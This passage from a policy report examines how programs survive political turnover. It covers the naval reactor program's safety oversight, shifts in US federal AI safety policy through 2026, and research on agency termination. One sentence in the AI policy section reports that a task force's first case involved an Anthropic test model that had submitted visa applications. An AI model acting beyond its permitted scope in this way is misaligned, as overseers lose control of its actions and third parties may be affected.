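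The claim also covers only reactors, not ships. Thresher sank during a deep dive in April 1963, killing all 129 people aboard. The Navy concluded that a pipe had probably burst and that the flooding had led to a reactor shutdown, leaving the submarine without the power to drive itself to the surface. Scorpion sank in May 1968 with 99 people aboard, and investigators never established why. The program's overview lists both submarines as "lost at sea."

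It is defensible to leave Thresher and Scorpion out of a count of reactor accidents because, as far as anyone knows, neither sinking began with a reactor failure. Still, the reactor's shutdown may have contributed to Thresher's loss, which such a count would not show. The Navy responded to Thresher with a separate program, SUBSAFE, to keep submarines watertight and able to surface. According to SpaceRef's *Space Station Incident Highlights Need For NASA Reorganization*, the Navy has not lost a SUBSAFE-certified submarine to a safety or maintenance problem. Scorpion was not fully certified.

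The accident count also leaves out the cost of cleaning up old sites. Houston told senators in *Statement of Admiral William Houston* (2026) that the program had about $7 billion in environmental liabilities, much of it for inactive facilities.

Outsiders can check only part of the safety record. The program's staff write its yearly safety reports, such as *Occupational Radiation Exposure from Naval Reactors' Department of Energy Facilities* (Mueller, Caskey and Tyson, 2026), and its director approves them. Most of the program's technical requirements are secret. It issued no public overview from 2021 through 2024, according to the Naval Reactors Historical Association's *2025 NNPP Annual Report (Gray Book)*.

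Some evidence about the program's safety comes from outside it. The Environmental Protection Agency and state governments have surveyed the waters and land around its bases. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University studied more than 370,000 shipyard workers and, by the program's account, found no cancer risk linked to radiation. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian reactors, reviews the safety analysis of each new naval design. But Reagan's order lets the director both write and enforce the program's safety rules. Congress ended a similar arrangement for civilian nuclear power in 1974 by splitting the Atomic Energy Commission, so that the agency promoting reactors would no longer regulate them.

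### How the program works

One office is responsible for a reactor from its design to its disposal. The most detailed public description comes from NASA's safety staff, who compared the program with the space shuttle program (NASA, 2003). At that time the headquarters had about 380 people, 300 of them engineers, and 25 section heads reported directly to the director. The contractors running the program's two laboratories received a fixed fee, so they had no bonus to lose by raising a problem late in a project.

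For a technical decision, a laboratory first sends headquarters a written recommendation, which must include any dissenting views. The laboratory does not ask in advance what answer headquarters wants. A headquarters engineer drafts a reply and circulates it to specialists in every field it affects, with a pink copy for the director. Each specialist must be satisfied that the action is sound, both in their specialty and overall. If they cannot agree, the objectors write a dissent, and the director either decides or orders more analysis. Bowman, the director at the time, said he was uncomfortable making an important decision if he heard no disagreement.

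The program's reactor safety section has no veto. The program treats safety as every engineer's job, and a safety dispute goes up to the director like any other. This prevents other engineers from leaving safety to a separate department, but it makes the outcome depend heavily on the director's judgment.

Crews must report any departure from normal operation, including blown fuses and training mistakes. The more serious reports go straight to the director, and other crews receive them too. The program aims to correct small faults before they combine into an accident.

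Rickover interviewed every officer who applied, and Houston still interviews hundreds of candidates himself. Officers and enlisted sailors spend 24 weeks in the classroom, then another 24 learning to operate a real reactor. Headquarters engineers commit to five years, and the program offers the best of them permanent jobs. Many stay much longer. Five headquarters veterans who later worked on the Columbia investigation had worked there for 30 to 38 years, according to the Naval Reactors Historical Association's *2003 Columbia Accident Investigation Board Report*. Houston told senators that competing employers were making it harder to attract such people.

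Selection and training have not always prevented dishonesty. In 2007 the Navy found that sailors on the submarine Hampton had skipped daily checks of the reactor's water chemistry and falsified the records. In 2014 it uncovered cheating on exams that qualified sailors as instructors at its training site in Charleston, South Carolina. Richardson told the Associated Press that the cheating had gone on for at least seven years and that the Navy was expelling at least 34 sailors.

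Neither case led to a reactor accident. But a system that depends on people reporting small faults needs accurate records, and in Charleston the people breaking the rules were preparing to teach new operators. The violations there went undetected for seven years, which is a long time in a program with so many inspections.

### What outside investigators found

The space shuttle Columbia broke up in February 2003. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that budget cuts had left NASA's safety organization short of people, independence and authority, and that its staff often accepted critical risks without adequate analysis. The board cited Naval Reactors and SUBSAFE as examples for NASA to learn from.

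NASA had begun its own comparison with the Navy in 2002. In May 2003, three months after the Columbia accident, its team and 15 senior managers attended a Naval Reactors seminar on the earlier loss of the shuttle Challenger. One of the program's laboratories had taught the seminar to more than 5,000 people since 1996.

Under the Navy's SUBSAFE program, a program manager who wants to waive a technical requirement needs permission from a separate technical authority. According to a transcript published by the Department of Energy, a speaker at an October 2003 hearing said this balance of power had "worked pretty well." Naval Reactors instead gives one office control of the reactors' budgets, schedules and safety. An agency that copied this arrangement without equally expert and cautious leaders could have less protection than before.

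The investigators were also not entirely independent. The Columbia board's executive secretary had worked at Naval Reactors headquarters until 2002, and several support staff were veterans of the program. NASA based its description of how the program works on a handful of meetings, and a Naval Reactors official helped write and verify it. NASA's team could describe the procedure for dissent, but the team had little opportunity to see whether junior engineers used it.

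GAO's 1991 review is better evidence because its auditors read the program's own fault reports. According to NASA, they examined over 1,700 of about 12,000 reports from nine reactors and found that the reported events were typically minor and that the program had reviewed them thoroughly. However, GAO could not count faults that crews had failed to report, and all nine reactors were on land rather than at sea.

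The program also owes some of its success to hiring unusually good people. A study of its recruiting, available from the Federation of American Scientists, describes its first staff as the "cream" of the Navy and other government technology programs. The study argues that the rest of the Energy Department could still learn from the program's methods. That may be true, but not every agency can hire the best people from all the others.

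### Why it has lasted

Legal protection cannot be the main reason the program has lasted, because it had already survived for 33 years when Reagan signed his order. The Synthetic Fuels Corporation had stronger rules against removing its directors but lasted less than six years. Naval Reactors also still needs new money from Congress every year. The Department of Energy (2025) requested $2.346 billion for the program for fiscal 2026.

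The program's secure mission explains more of its survival across administrations than its safety record does. The Navy is its only customer, and no other power source lets a submarine stay fast and hidden for months. The Air Force and the Atomic Energy Commission spent about 15 years and $1 billion trying to build a nuclear-powered bomber. John F. Kennedy cancelled it in March 1961, two months after taking office, when missiles and ordinary bombers could already do its job.

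The program's safety record and the executive order protecting it did not stop the Navy from retiring all nine of its nuclear-powered cruisers in the 1990s, because conventional ships could do similar work for less money. Naval Reactors was responsible for the cruisers' reactors, with the same director, training and legal protection as for its submarines.

Bipartisan support also helped, though the program's mission probably accounts for most of it. A Democratic House and a Republican Senate passed the 1984 law. In 1999, a Republican Congress and Bill Clinton kept Reagan's order in force when they reorganized the Energy Department's nuclear work.

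A secure mission does not explain the American program's safety record. The Soviet navy had an equally secure reason to keep nuclear submarines, but it had several fatal reactor accidents, including those on K-19 in 1961 and K-431 in 1985. Soviet designs and factories also differed, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of culture, but it suggests that an uncontested program can survive without being safe. The American safety record has helped the program keep access to more than 150 foreign ports, many of which might have closed to its ships after a serious accident.

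Legal protection and long careers seem to have done the most to keep Rickover's methods in place after he left. The program has logged at least 2,200 accident-free reactor-years since NASA's 2003 report, which came more than two decades after he retired. This record is good evidence that the program no longer depends on its founder, although it still gives his successors unusual power.

The Navy again wants nuclear-powered surface warships other than carriers. Trevithick (2026) reported in *Nuclear-Powered Trump Class Battleships Will Reverse One Of The Navy's "Largest Mistakes"* that the Navy's top officer, in May 2026, called giving them up one of the service's "largest mistakes." The planned battleships carry Trump's name, which may make a later president more likely to cancel them. If that happened, Naval Reactors would still be responsible for the reactors on submarines and carriers.

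## US federal AI safety policy from 2023 to 2026

Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI on January 20, 2025, the day he returned to office. Congress had protected Ronald Reagan's order on naval reactors by writing it into law less than three years after he signed it, but it never did this for Biden's order. Government testing of AI models continued, and the Trump administration expanded it in 2026. But companies no longer have any federal duty to report their safety tests, and the administration has not tried to restore that duty.

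### Biden's order

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. Its strongest provision relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defense. Companies training the largest AI models had to tell the government about them and share the results of certain safety tests. The rule covered models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, probably more than any company had used by then. A company did not need permission to release a model, even if its test results were bad.

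To help carry out the order, the Commerce Department set up the AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurements and technical standards. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed voluntary agreements that let the institute test their new models before release.

The institute was small. Goldman (2026), in *Trump’s AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*, reports that a 2024 spending bill included up to $10 million to establish it. Also in 2024, the Washington Post found that NIST was short of staff in important technical fields and that many of its buildings were in poor condition. While Biden was in office, Congress did not pass a law making the institute permanent.

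### The reversal of 2025

Trump's revocation of Biden's AI executive order ended its reporting rule, which relied on the Defense Production Act, after less than fifteen months. The act itself remained in force. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the AI Safety Institute, stepped down soon after the inauguration and later joined Anthropic. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

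The Trump administration argued that Biden's rules slowed an industry in which American companies led the world. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) calls Biden's policies "overreaching and harmful" and his approach "top-down." It argues that government should work with companies and not stifle them. Trump's advisers also objected to licensing, which would require companies to get government approval for their models.

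The objection to licensing applies poorly to Biden's order, which did not require licenses. Reporting a few test results was also a small burden for companies that could afford to train such models. A better argument was that a reporting rule could grow into a licensing system, and that a president should not create such a system under a law meant for defense production without asking Congress.

Critics of Trump's approach doubt that voluntary cooperation is enough. Gary McGraw, who runs a nonprofit that studies the security of AI systems, told Goldman that his group had identified 23 risks inside the parts of large language models that only their makers can see. He wants regulators to open those parts to outside scrutiny. Biden's rule would have only partly met this objection, because the companies ran the required tests themselves. But until January 2025, it gave the government a legal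 right to the results.

The change of administration clearly caused the reversal. The 2024 Republican platform had promised to repeal Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, and Trump did so within hours of taking office. Unlike the Super Collider and Constellation, the order had no cost overrun or failed test that could otherwise explain its end. Kamala Harris, Trump's opponent, had announced the AI Safety Institute as vice president and would very probably have kept both the institute and the order.

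### Mythos and the return to testing

The administration changed course in spring 2026 after Anthropic developed Mythos, a model that could find and exploit security flaws in software. Officials worried about what such a model could do to government systems and infrastructure. In early May CAISI announced agreements to evaluate models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release. It had already completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

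Most of those evaluations must have come before the new agreements, so testing continued through the reversal. The number of evaluations is weaker evidence about safety, since it does not show how thorough the tests were or whether any company changed a model because of them.

Revoking the reporting rule probably mattered little for Mythos, because Anthropic had agreed to government testing in 2024. It mattered more for Google, Microsoft and xAI, which did not reach agreements with CAISI until more than fifteen months later. In the meantime, no federal rule required them to share safety results.

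CAISI's leadership changed more than its testing did. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became its head in April 2026, and the administration dismissed him within days. Unnamed officials told reporters that nobody had told them about the appointment. Chris Fall, who had worked at the Energy Department during Trump's first term, replaced Burns.

The dismissal gives some support to a warning from Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, that evaluations could become "another political tool." At the time, the administration was in a dispute with Anthropic, which it had labeled a national security threat after the company refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models. None of this shows that politics affected a test result, but a testing body is less able to resist pressure when its head can lose the job in a few days.

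Funding was another weakness. In January 2026 Congress provided $55 million for NIST's AI research and measurement, and up to $10 million to expand CAISI, the same ceiling it had set for the original institute in 2024. The America First Policy Institute, a conservative research group, thought CAISI was underfunded compared with similar institutes abroad.

For a few weeks it looked as if the administration might go further than Biden had. On May 6 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, said officials were considering an order under which companies would release models only after they were "proven safe — just like an FDA drug." Companies cannot sell a new drug without FDA approval, so such a system would have been the kind of licensing that Trump's advisers had opposed.

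The order that Trump signed on June 2 did not create such a system. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives the full text, which works as follows:

- Agencies would develop secret tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks.
- The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which specializes in electronic intelligence and codebreaking, would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models."
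- Developers could choose to give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners.
- The government would help choose those partners, so that hospitals, banks and utilities, for example, could fix their systems early.

The order expressly rules out using this section to create a mandatory licensing or approval system. It does not name CAISI, which had done the government's testing until then, and it gives NIST's director only a consulting role. The new system is narrower than Biden's because it covers hacking ability but not other dangers, such as help with biological weapons. Rob van der Veer, who leads an open project on AI security, supports testing models but points out that testing does not secure the systems built on them. He thinks engineers should assume that a model can still fail.

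The return to testing happened under the same president, so a change of administration cannot explain it. The closest parallel is Angela Merkel's decision after Fukushima to drop a recent policy because a danger had become harder to ignore, though she also went on to change the law.

### The president's statements and the September accord

Trump's public statements changed several times that fall. On September 14, he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax," as the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). The next day, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described him as still opposed to regulation.

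Two weeks later, after a series of safety failures at AI companies, Trump invited their leaders to the White House to sign an accord. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page document that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing," including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were among the signers.

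Trump called the accord "morally binding." A company that broke it would face no legal penalty, though the text mentions possible future "laws or regulations." Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start," while Trump's adviser David Sacks credited the president with getting companies to accept responsibility. Vice President JD Vance said the same day that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

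In early November Trump said "I don't mind guardrails," as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). But on November 19 he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation," according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). His tone had softened since the "hoax" remark, but his position on binding rules had hardly changed.

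Congress did not fill the gap with legislation. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft from Senate negotiators that would also give AI companies a legal duty of care. By September 29 the talks had stalled, and it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bill before the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). A Republican senator then blocked a separate AI safety bill from Virginia Democrat Mark Warner, according to an October 1 report (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*).

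### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4 Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. The name comes from his order, signed on the day of the accord, telling federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence." The force coordinates policy and does not build AI, unlike the single government project that some people have proposed.

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the Super Intelligence Force. Its other leaders are Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

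The Super Intelligence Force has a broad mandate. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that it will coordinate the federal effort to keep the United States ahead in AI and consult companies, consumers, religious organizations and others. Trump announced it on social media, and The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) noted that he had not said what it would be able to do. It appears to rest on the president's general authority over the executive branch, which a successor could use to dissolve it.

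The task force adopted its charter on October 15. The charter gave it 120 days, until about February 12, 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. The task force asked the president's science advisers for a report on three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and other technology with military uses; and "model control and accountability" (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). That range is wider than the June order's and closer to Biden's.

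Michael is to build a system through which AI companies can warn the government early about security breaches and other problems. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late reports. But the first meeting did not cover any new laws or rules, so it is unclear what would happen to a company that reported late. Agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission can take enforcement action against a company only if it has broken a law they enforce.

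### What ended, what continued and what came back

| Policy | Legal basis | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies' duty to report safety tests | Executive order, using the Defense Production Act | Ended in January 2025 |
| AI Safety Institute | Commerce Department decision and yearly appropriations | Continues as CAISI |
| Government testing of unreleased models | Voluntary agreements | Continues, with more companies since May 2026 |
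| White House support for testing the most capable models | Executive order, voluntary for companies | Came back in June 2026, limited to hacking ability |
| Reports from companies to the government | Voluntary accord and a task force | Coming back since October 2026, for incidents and with no new legal duty |
| Federal definition of AI | Statute | Unchanged |

The voluntary agreements lasted longer than the legal duty, probably because they required little of the new administration and gave it useful information, whereas the duty was part of an order that Trump had promised to repeal. The agreements are also easier to leave, so their survival so far does not show that a company would honor one when a bad test result threatened an important release.

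Trump could change the government's terminology on his own, but the legal definition of AI was harder to change because Congress had enacted it in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 (text reproduced by CustomsMobile). Biden's order had used that definition, and Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI* (2026) reports that Trump's order temporarily applies it to "super intelligence". Trump's science adviser had 60 days to propose a new definition to Congress.

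### State laws

California adopted part of Biden's approach to AI safety after the federal government dropped it. The state's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in Biden's order.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). This audit requirement goes further than anything in Biden's order.

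In December 2025, Trump tried to discourage state AI laws with an executive order, arguing that companies should not face different and costly rules in each state. He told the Justice Department to challenge these laws in court, but a president cannot repeal them. Illinois enacted its AI law seven months later.

The Senate negotiators' draft of September 2026 would have overridden the states with one set of federal rules for developers. It would also have given federal officials the power to block unsafe models but let them decide when to use it, so a president who opposed that power could have appointed officials who would never use it.

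## Which programs survive turnover, and the devices used to protect them

Famous cancellations are a biased sample. The Super Collider and Biden's AI order are well known partly because people fought over them, while many other programs ended quietly or carried on. Surviving programs can mislead too. Political scientist Eric Patashnik told the Niskanen Center that people think government programs are immortal because they look at Social Security and the interstate highways and don't see the programs that died. Political scientists have tried to correct for both problems by counting endings across hundreds of agencies and programs.

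### How often agencies and programs end

The old belief that agencies are immortal rested partly on a 1976 study by Herbert Kaufman, who examined 421 agencies and found that only 27 had ended. His sample favored survivors because it left out every agency that began after 1923 and closed before 1973.

Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, avoided this problem by using the government's official directory to list 426 agencies created between 1946 and 1997. By the end of 1997, 251 of them, or 59 percent, had ended. The paper gives 62 percent, which does not match its own counts. Lewis did not count an agency as ended if it had only changed its name or moved intact to another department.

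Lewis then estimated how political conditions affected the risk that an agency would end in a given year. The risk was about 67 percent higher under a president from a different party than the one in office when the agency began. It was about twice as high when one party controlled both Congress and the presidency as when the parties shared power. Lewis reports an increase of 236 percent for an agency that had gone from one party's full control to the other's, but he seems to have added the separate percentages. This kind of model requires multiplying the effects, which gives almost five times the original risk.

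These figures cover organizations, whose work often continues elsewhere after they close. When Congress closed the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, it gave the remaining tasks to a new board in the Transportation Department. Organizations can also survive while their programs change. NASA counts as a survivor in such data, although its planned destination for astronauts has changed repeatedly.

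Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell came closer to measuring whether the work itself survives by following federal domestic programs created between 1971 and 2003. According to Patashnik, they found that a program had a 4 to 5 percent chance each year of ending or changing form during its first decade. At that rate, 34 to 40 percent of programs would end or change within ten years. The risk was higher when the party makeup of Congress had shifted since the program was created. In Lewis's data, by contrast, a new House majority had little clear effect unless the presidency also changed hands. The results may differ because Congress can shrink or rewrite a program in a spending bill without touching the agency that runs it.

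A new agency's risk of being closed can rise for some years before it falls. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, reason that creating an agency is a gamble and closing one is costly and hard to undo, so politicians have reason to wait and see how a new agency performs. They also found that agencies were less likely to end when money was tight, contrary to the common view that deficits lead to program cancellations. Congress did end the Super Collider while trying to reduce the deficit, but that was a construction project with most of its costs still ahead, unlike a typical agency.

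### Do protected agencies last longer?

Efforts to protect agencies might be pointless if well over half end within a few decades. In *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, Lewis (2004) tested this with nearly the same set of agencies. He recorded which ones had features that limit a president's influence, such as fixed terms for their leaders or exemption from the usual budget review by the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). He estimated each feature's effect while holding the others constant.

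| Feature | Estimated chance of surviving 50 years |
|---|---|
| Exempt from normal OMB budget review | Close to 60 percent, against 20 percent for other agencies |
| Limits on how many leaders may come from one party | More than twice as high as without them |
| Created by statute | 20 to 30 percentage points higher than if created by executive action |
| Leaders with fixed terms | About 35 percent, against 25 percent |
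| Run by a board or commission | About a third as high as for an agency with a single head |

Politicians often create boards to keep an agency independent, but Lewis suggests that boards are easier targets because critics see them as slow and inefficient. However, boards whose members had fixed terms and came from both parties lasted much longer than ordinary agencies.

Lewis thinks protected agencies survive mainly because their policies stay close to what the middle of Congress wants. His best evidence is that agencies with fixed terms and party limits lasted longer, even though these features do not make an agency legally harder to close. But he assumed the link to congressional opinion because nobody had a measure of policy that worked across agencies. Congress may also have given the strongest protection to the agencies it already valued most. Lewis controlled for the type of work each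 agency did and for divided government when it was created, but he could not rule this out.

The 50-year figures also depend heavily on the model, since only agencies created by 1947 could have reached that age by 1997. The estimate for fixed terms is the least certain in the table. Individual cases can also differ greatly from the average. The Synthetic Fuels Corporation, for example, was well protected but short-lived.

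### An illustration of survival over several transitions

Suppose, purely for illustration, that every change of president carries the same chance, h, that the new administration will reverse a strategy, and that each transition is independent of the others. The strategy then survives n transitions with probability (1 − h)^n. If h is 0.3:

| Transitions | Calculation | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
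| 1 | 0.7 | 70 percent |
| 2 | 0.7 × 0.7 | 49 percent |
| 3 | 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 | 34 percent |

If a strategy faces a 30 percent risk of being dropped at each transition, and the transitions are independent, it will probably survive any one of them but has only a 34 percent chance of surviving three. Real transitions are not independent, because a strategy that survives one often has qualities, such as support in both parties, that help it survive the next. If half of all strategies face a 10 percent risk at each transition and the other half face 50 percent, the average risk at the first transition is still 30 percent, but 43 percent of the strategies survive all three because the fragile ones drop out early.

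The value of h also varies. Lewis's results suggest that it is higher when the presidency changes party, and higher still if the new president's party controls Congress. It probably falls as a project nears completion and rises when costs jump or the original threat disappears. The formula leaves out reversals between transitions, such as those that ended Clinch River and both versions of FutureGen.

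### Why politicians tie their successors' hands

The political scientist Terry Moe argued that groups in power insulate agencies from political control because they fear losing power. *Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty and Policy Insulation* (de Figueiredo, 2001) quotes his point that a group in power can design an agency but "does not own what it creates." Its opponents may control the agency after the next election. The group therefore writes detailed rules, limits political oversight and gives professionals and courts a larger role. In the United States, it tries to put these protections into law, because laws are hard to repeal when a bill can fail at so many points. A parliamentary majority can repeal a law more easily.

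Rules that stop a future opponent from changing an agency also stop its creators from correcting it. Moe thought that winning groups knowingly accept structures they would never choose on technical grounds alone.

Lewis points out that if losing an election is the danger, the winners can presumably change the protective law too. The theory therefore works only if passing laws stays difficult after an election, or if the new majority has little wish to change that law. The end of the Synthetic Fuels Corporation fits his criticism, since neither condition held.

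De Figueiredo adds that groups differ in how likely they are to lose. He models politics as a repeated game in which two groups gain power by chance, and each can dismantle the other's programs or protect its own. When one group usually wins, only the weaker group protects its programs, because it may wait a long time for another chance to govern. The stronger group has less reason to do so, since it can expect to be back in power soon. When elections are closer, it is more common in the model for both groups to protect their programs or for neither to. Closer elections can also encourage restraint, because each group knows that the other will soon be able to retaliate.

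That last, surprising result depends on both sides gaining enough from cooperation. It may help explain why missile defense research continued under presidents of both parties. Such cooperation did not save Biden's AI order, perhaps because Trump's party saw little in it worth keeping.

Those with the most reason to protect a program from their successors may be the least able to do so. A president who expects to lose can sign an order alone, but needs Congress for a statute, a multi-year appropriation or a new corporation. Successors can also try to undo the protections. *Agency Problems and the Politics of Administrative Reorganization*, which tracks every Swedish executive agency from 1960 to 2014, argues that governments often reorganize agencies to remove protections left by earlier governments.

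### The devices and how they fail

Congress can specify in statute, in detail, what an agency must do or build, as it did with NASA's Space Launch System, but a later Congress can undo it. Scheffler (2024) examined the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, and found that Congress and the courts had repealed or scaled back several of its most consequential provisions. Some never took effect, including a long-term care insurance program that Congress repealed in January 2013 before it had enrolled anyone. Scheffler attributes such losses partly to trade-offs between getting a law passed and making it last.

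Multiyear funding spares a program some of the annual votes that wore down the Super Collider. In 2004 Congress set aside $5.6 billion over ten years for Project BioShield, so that drug companies would trust the government to buy vaccines and treatments for use after a biological, chemical or nuclear attack. Developing such products can take longer than a presidential term, and few other customers would want them. Congress later moved some of the money to other health programs. Multiyear funding can also expire before the work is done, as FutureGen's did.

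Fixed terms, such as the eight-year term of the Navy's reactor chief, let officials stay in office when the president changes. How well they protect an official depends on whether the president may fire that person early. Congress introduced ten-year terms for FBI directors in 1976, but no law restricts their removal. Trump fired James Comey in 2017, less than four years into his term.

A board with staggered terms gives a program more protection, because a new president must wait for seats to open before choosing a majority. But Susan Snyder and Barry Weingast, whose work Lewis cites, found that presidents typically needed only about two years to gain a majority on the National Labor Relations Board through new appointments. A president can also leave seats empty until the board cannot act, as Reagan did with the Synthetic Fuels Corporation.

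Government corporations run more like businesses and can avoid annual appropriations if they earn their own income. The Tennessee Valley Authority, which Congress created in 1933, funds itself by selling electricity. Its customers give it support outside Washington that a corporation dependent on federal subsidies lacks. But the president still chooses its directors, and in spring 2025 Trump removed enough of them to leave the board without a quorum.

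At a contractor-run laboratory, the government owns the site or pays for the work, but a university or company employs the staff, so a new president cannot appoint the managers directly. The University of California ran the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory alone from 1943 to 2006, through eleven changes of president. It lost sole control after the Energy Department opened the contract to competition because of security and management failures.

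Such laboratories also remain exposed to budget cuts. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which the California Institute of Technology runs for NASA, laid off about 530 people in February 2024 after NASA reduced spending on a mission to bring rocks back from Mars. NASA did so because it was unsure how much money Congress would provide. Lewis left this laboratory and other research institutions out of his data, so his results cannot be used to compare how long contractor-run laboratories and ordinary agencies last.

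Treaties help protect programs because foreign governments will object if a country leaves. They work best when the partners also share control of the money, as CERN's members do. Otherwise a president can withdraw from the treaty, as George W. Bush did from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, or Congress can withhold the money, as it did from ITER in 2008.

Contract penalties make programs expensive to cancel. In October 2010 Britain's new prime minister, David Cameron, told Parliament that contracts signed under the previous government would make cancelling the second of two aircraft carriers cost more than building it. Britain built both. Most US government contracts give weaker protection because they let the government terminate for convenience. Stronger penalties would also protect bad projects, and a determined government may decide to pay, as Germany eventually did over its nuclear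 plants.

### Trump v. Slaughter

In March 2025 Trump fired two members of the Federal Trade Commission, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. According to Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Overturns Independent Agency Removal Protections* (2026), the law gave commissioners seven-year terms and let the president remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office." The administration accused Slaughter of none of these. Michigan Public reported that the administration told her that keeping her would be inconsistent with its priorities.

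On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 for Trump. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) sets out the majority's reasoning. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so anyone else who uses that power must answer to the president. It took this to mean that the president must be able to fire them. In its view, the FTC uses executive power because it writes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues in federal court.

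The three dissenting justices replied that the Constitution does not mention removal and that Congress had created agencies of this kind since 1887. They also asked why the Federal Reserve should be treated differently. In a separate case that day, Trump v. Cook, the Court had upheld protection from removal for the Reserve's governors because of the Reserve's "distinct historical tradition."

The decision formally covers only the FTC, but the Congressional Research Service thinks that members of dozens of similar bodies can probably no longer rely on their protection against being fired. The Court left open what happens to judges on specialized courts such as the Tax Court, and whether a president can directly fire lower-ranking officials whom agency heads appoint.

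For long technology programs, the ruling most clearly weakens fixed terms and multi-member boards. Party limits, which cap the number of seats one party may hold, also become much weaker, because a president who can fire the other party's members can leave their seats empty. Trump had already dismissed a Democratic member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in June 2025. Lewis's estimates for these features come from a period when the protections generally held, so they probably overstate how well the features would work now.

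His strongest result was for agencies that bypass the usual budget review, and the ruling did not address budget review. But in February 2025 Trump ordered the White House budget office to review independent agencies' spending for consistency with his policies. The order reduces their financial independence without changing the law, although a later president could revoke it.

Congress could still require a quorum or a supermajority vote before a board can act, two options the Congressional Research Service mentions. If the president's party holds only a bare majority of seats, a supermajority rule would require at least one vote from the other side. Either rule would make an agency harder to redirect, but it would also make it easier to paralyze, which would be little help to a program that has to keep making decisions. Congress could instead take powers back from the agencies, but Justice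 Neil Gorsuch expects that presidents would veto such laws, so supporters might need two-thirds of both chambers to override them.

### The disputes over withheld money

In July 2025 Congress approved President Trump's request to cancel about $9 billion in spending, mostly for foreign aid. The total included $1.1 billion for the Corporation for Public Broadcasting. For decades Congress had funded the corporation two years in advance to shield it from political pressure. Within weeks of the vote, the corporation announced that it would close.

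The Senate approved that cancellation 51 to 48. Ordinary spending bills usually need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, but under the Impoundment Control Act a simple majority can pass a cancellation the president has requested. A narrow majority can therefore undo part of a deal that needed support from both parties. Multi-year funding is especially vulnerable because it leaves more unspent money for a later Congress to take back.

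In late August 2025 Trump proposed cancelling another $4.9 billion in foreign aid, timing the request so that the money would expire during the 45-day hold without a vote in Congress. GAO considers this tactic illegal. In September the Supreme Court let the administration keep withholding about $4 billion while the case continued. The majority thought the act probably barred the aid groups' lawsuit, but it did not finally decide whether the tactic was lawful. The White House used the tactic again in September 2026.

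GAO also found in 2025 that agencies had illegally withheld money for electric vehicle chargers and for Head Start, a preschool program for poor children. The administration disputed such findings, and GAO cannot order an agency to spend. If the intended recipients cannot sue, a president may be able to withhold the money for months at little legal risk.

Money that never expires is safe from a rescission request timed to the end of the fiscal year, though Congress can still rescind it. An agency can also protect money by committing it to contracts early, since rescissions normally apply only to uncommitted funds, but the administration can usually still terminate the contracts. This strategy also creates pressure to sign before a design is ready, which was one of the problems with NASA's second launch tower.

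These disputes indirectly affect most of the other devices, because a program protected by a detailed statute, a contractor-run laboratory or a treaty commitment still needs money every year. Programs with their own income, such as the Tennessee Valley Authority, are the safest, but a research program rarely has anything to sell before it succeeds.

### The case against insulation

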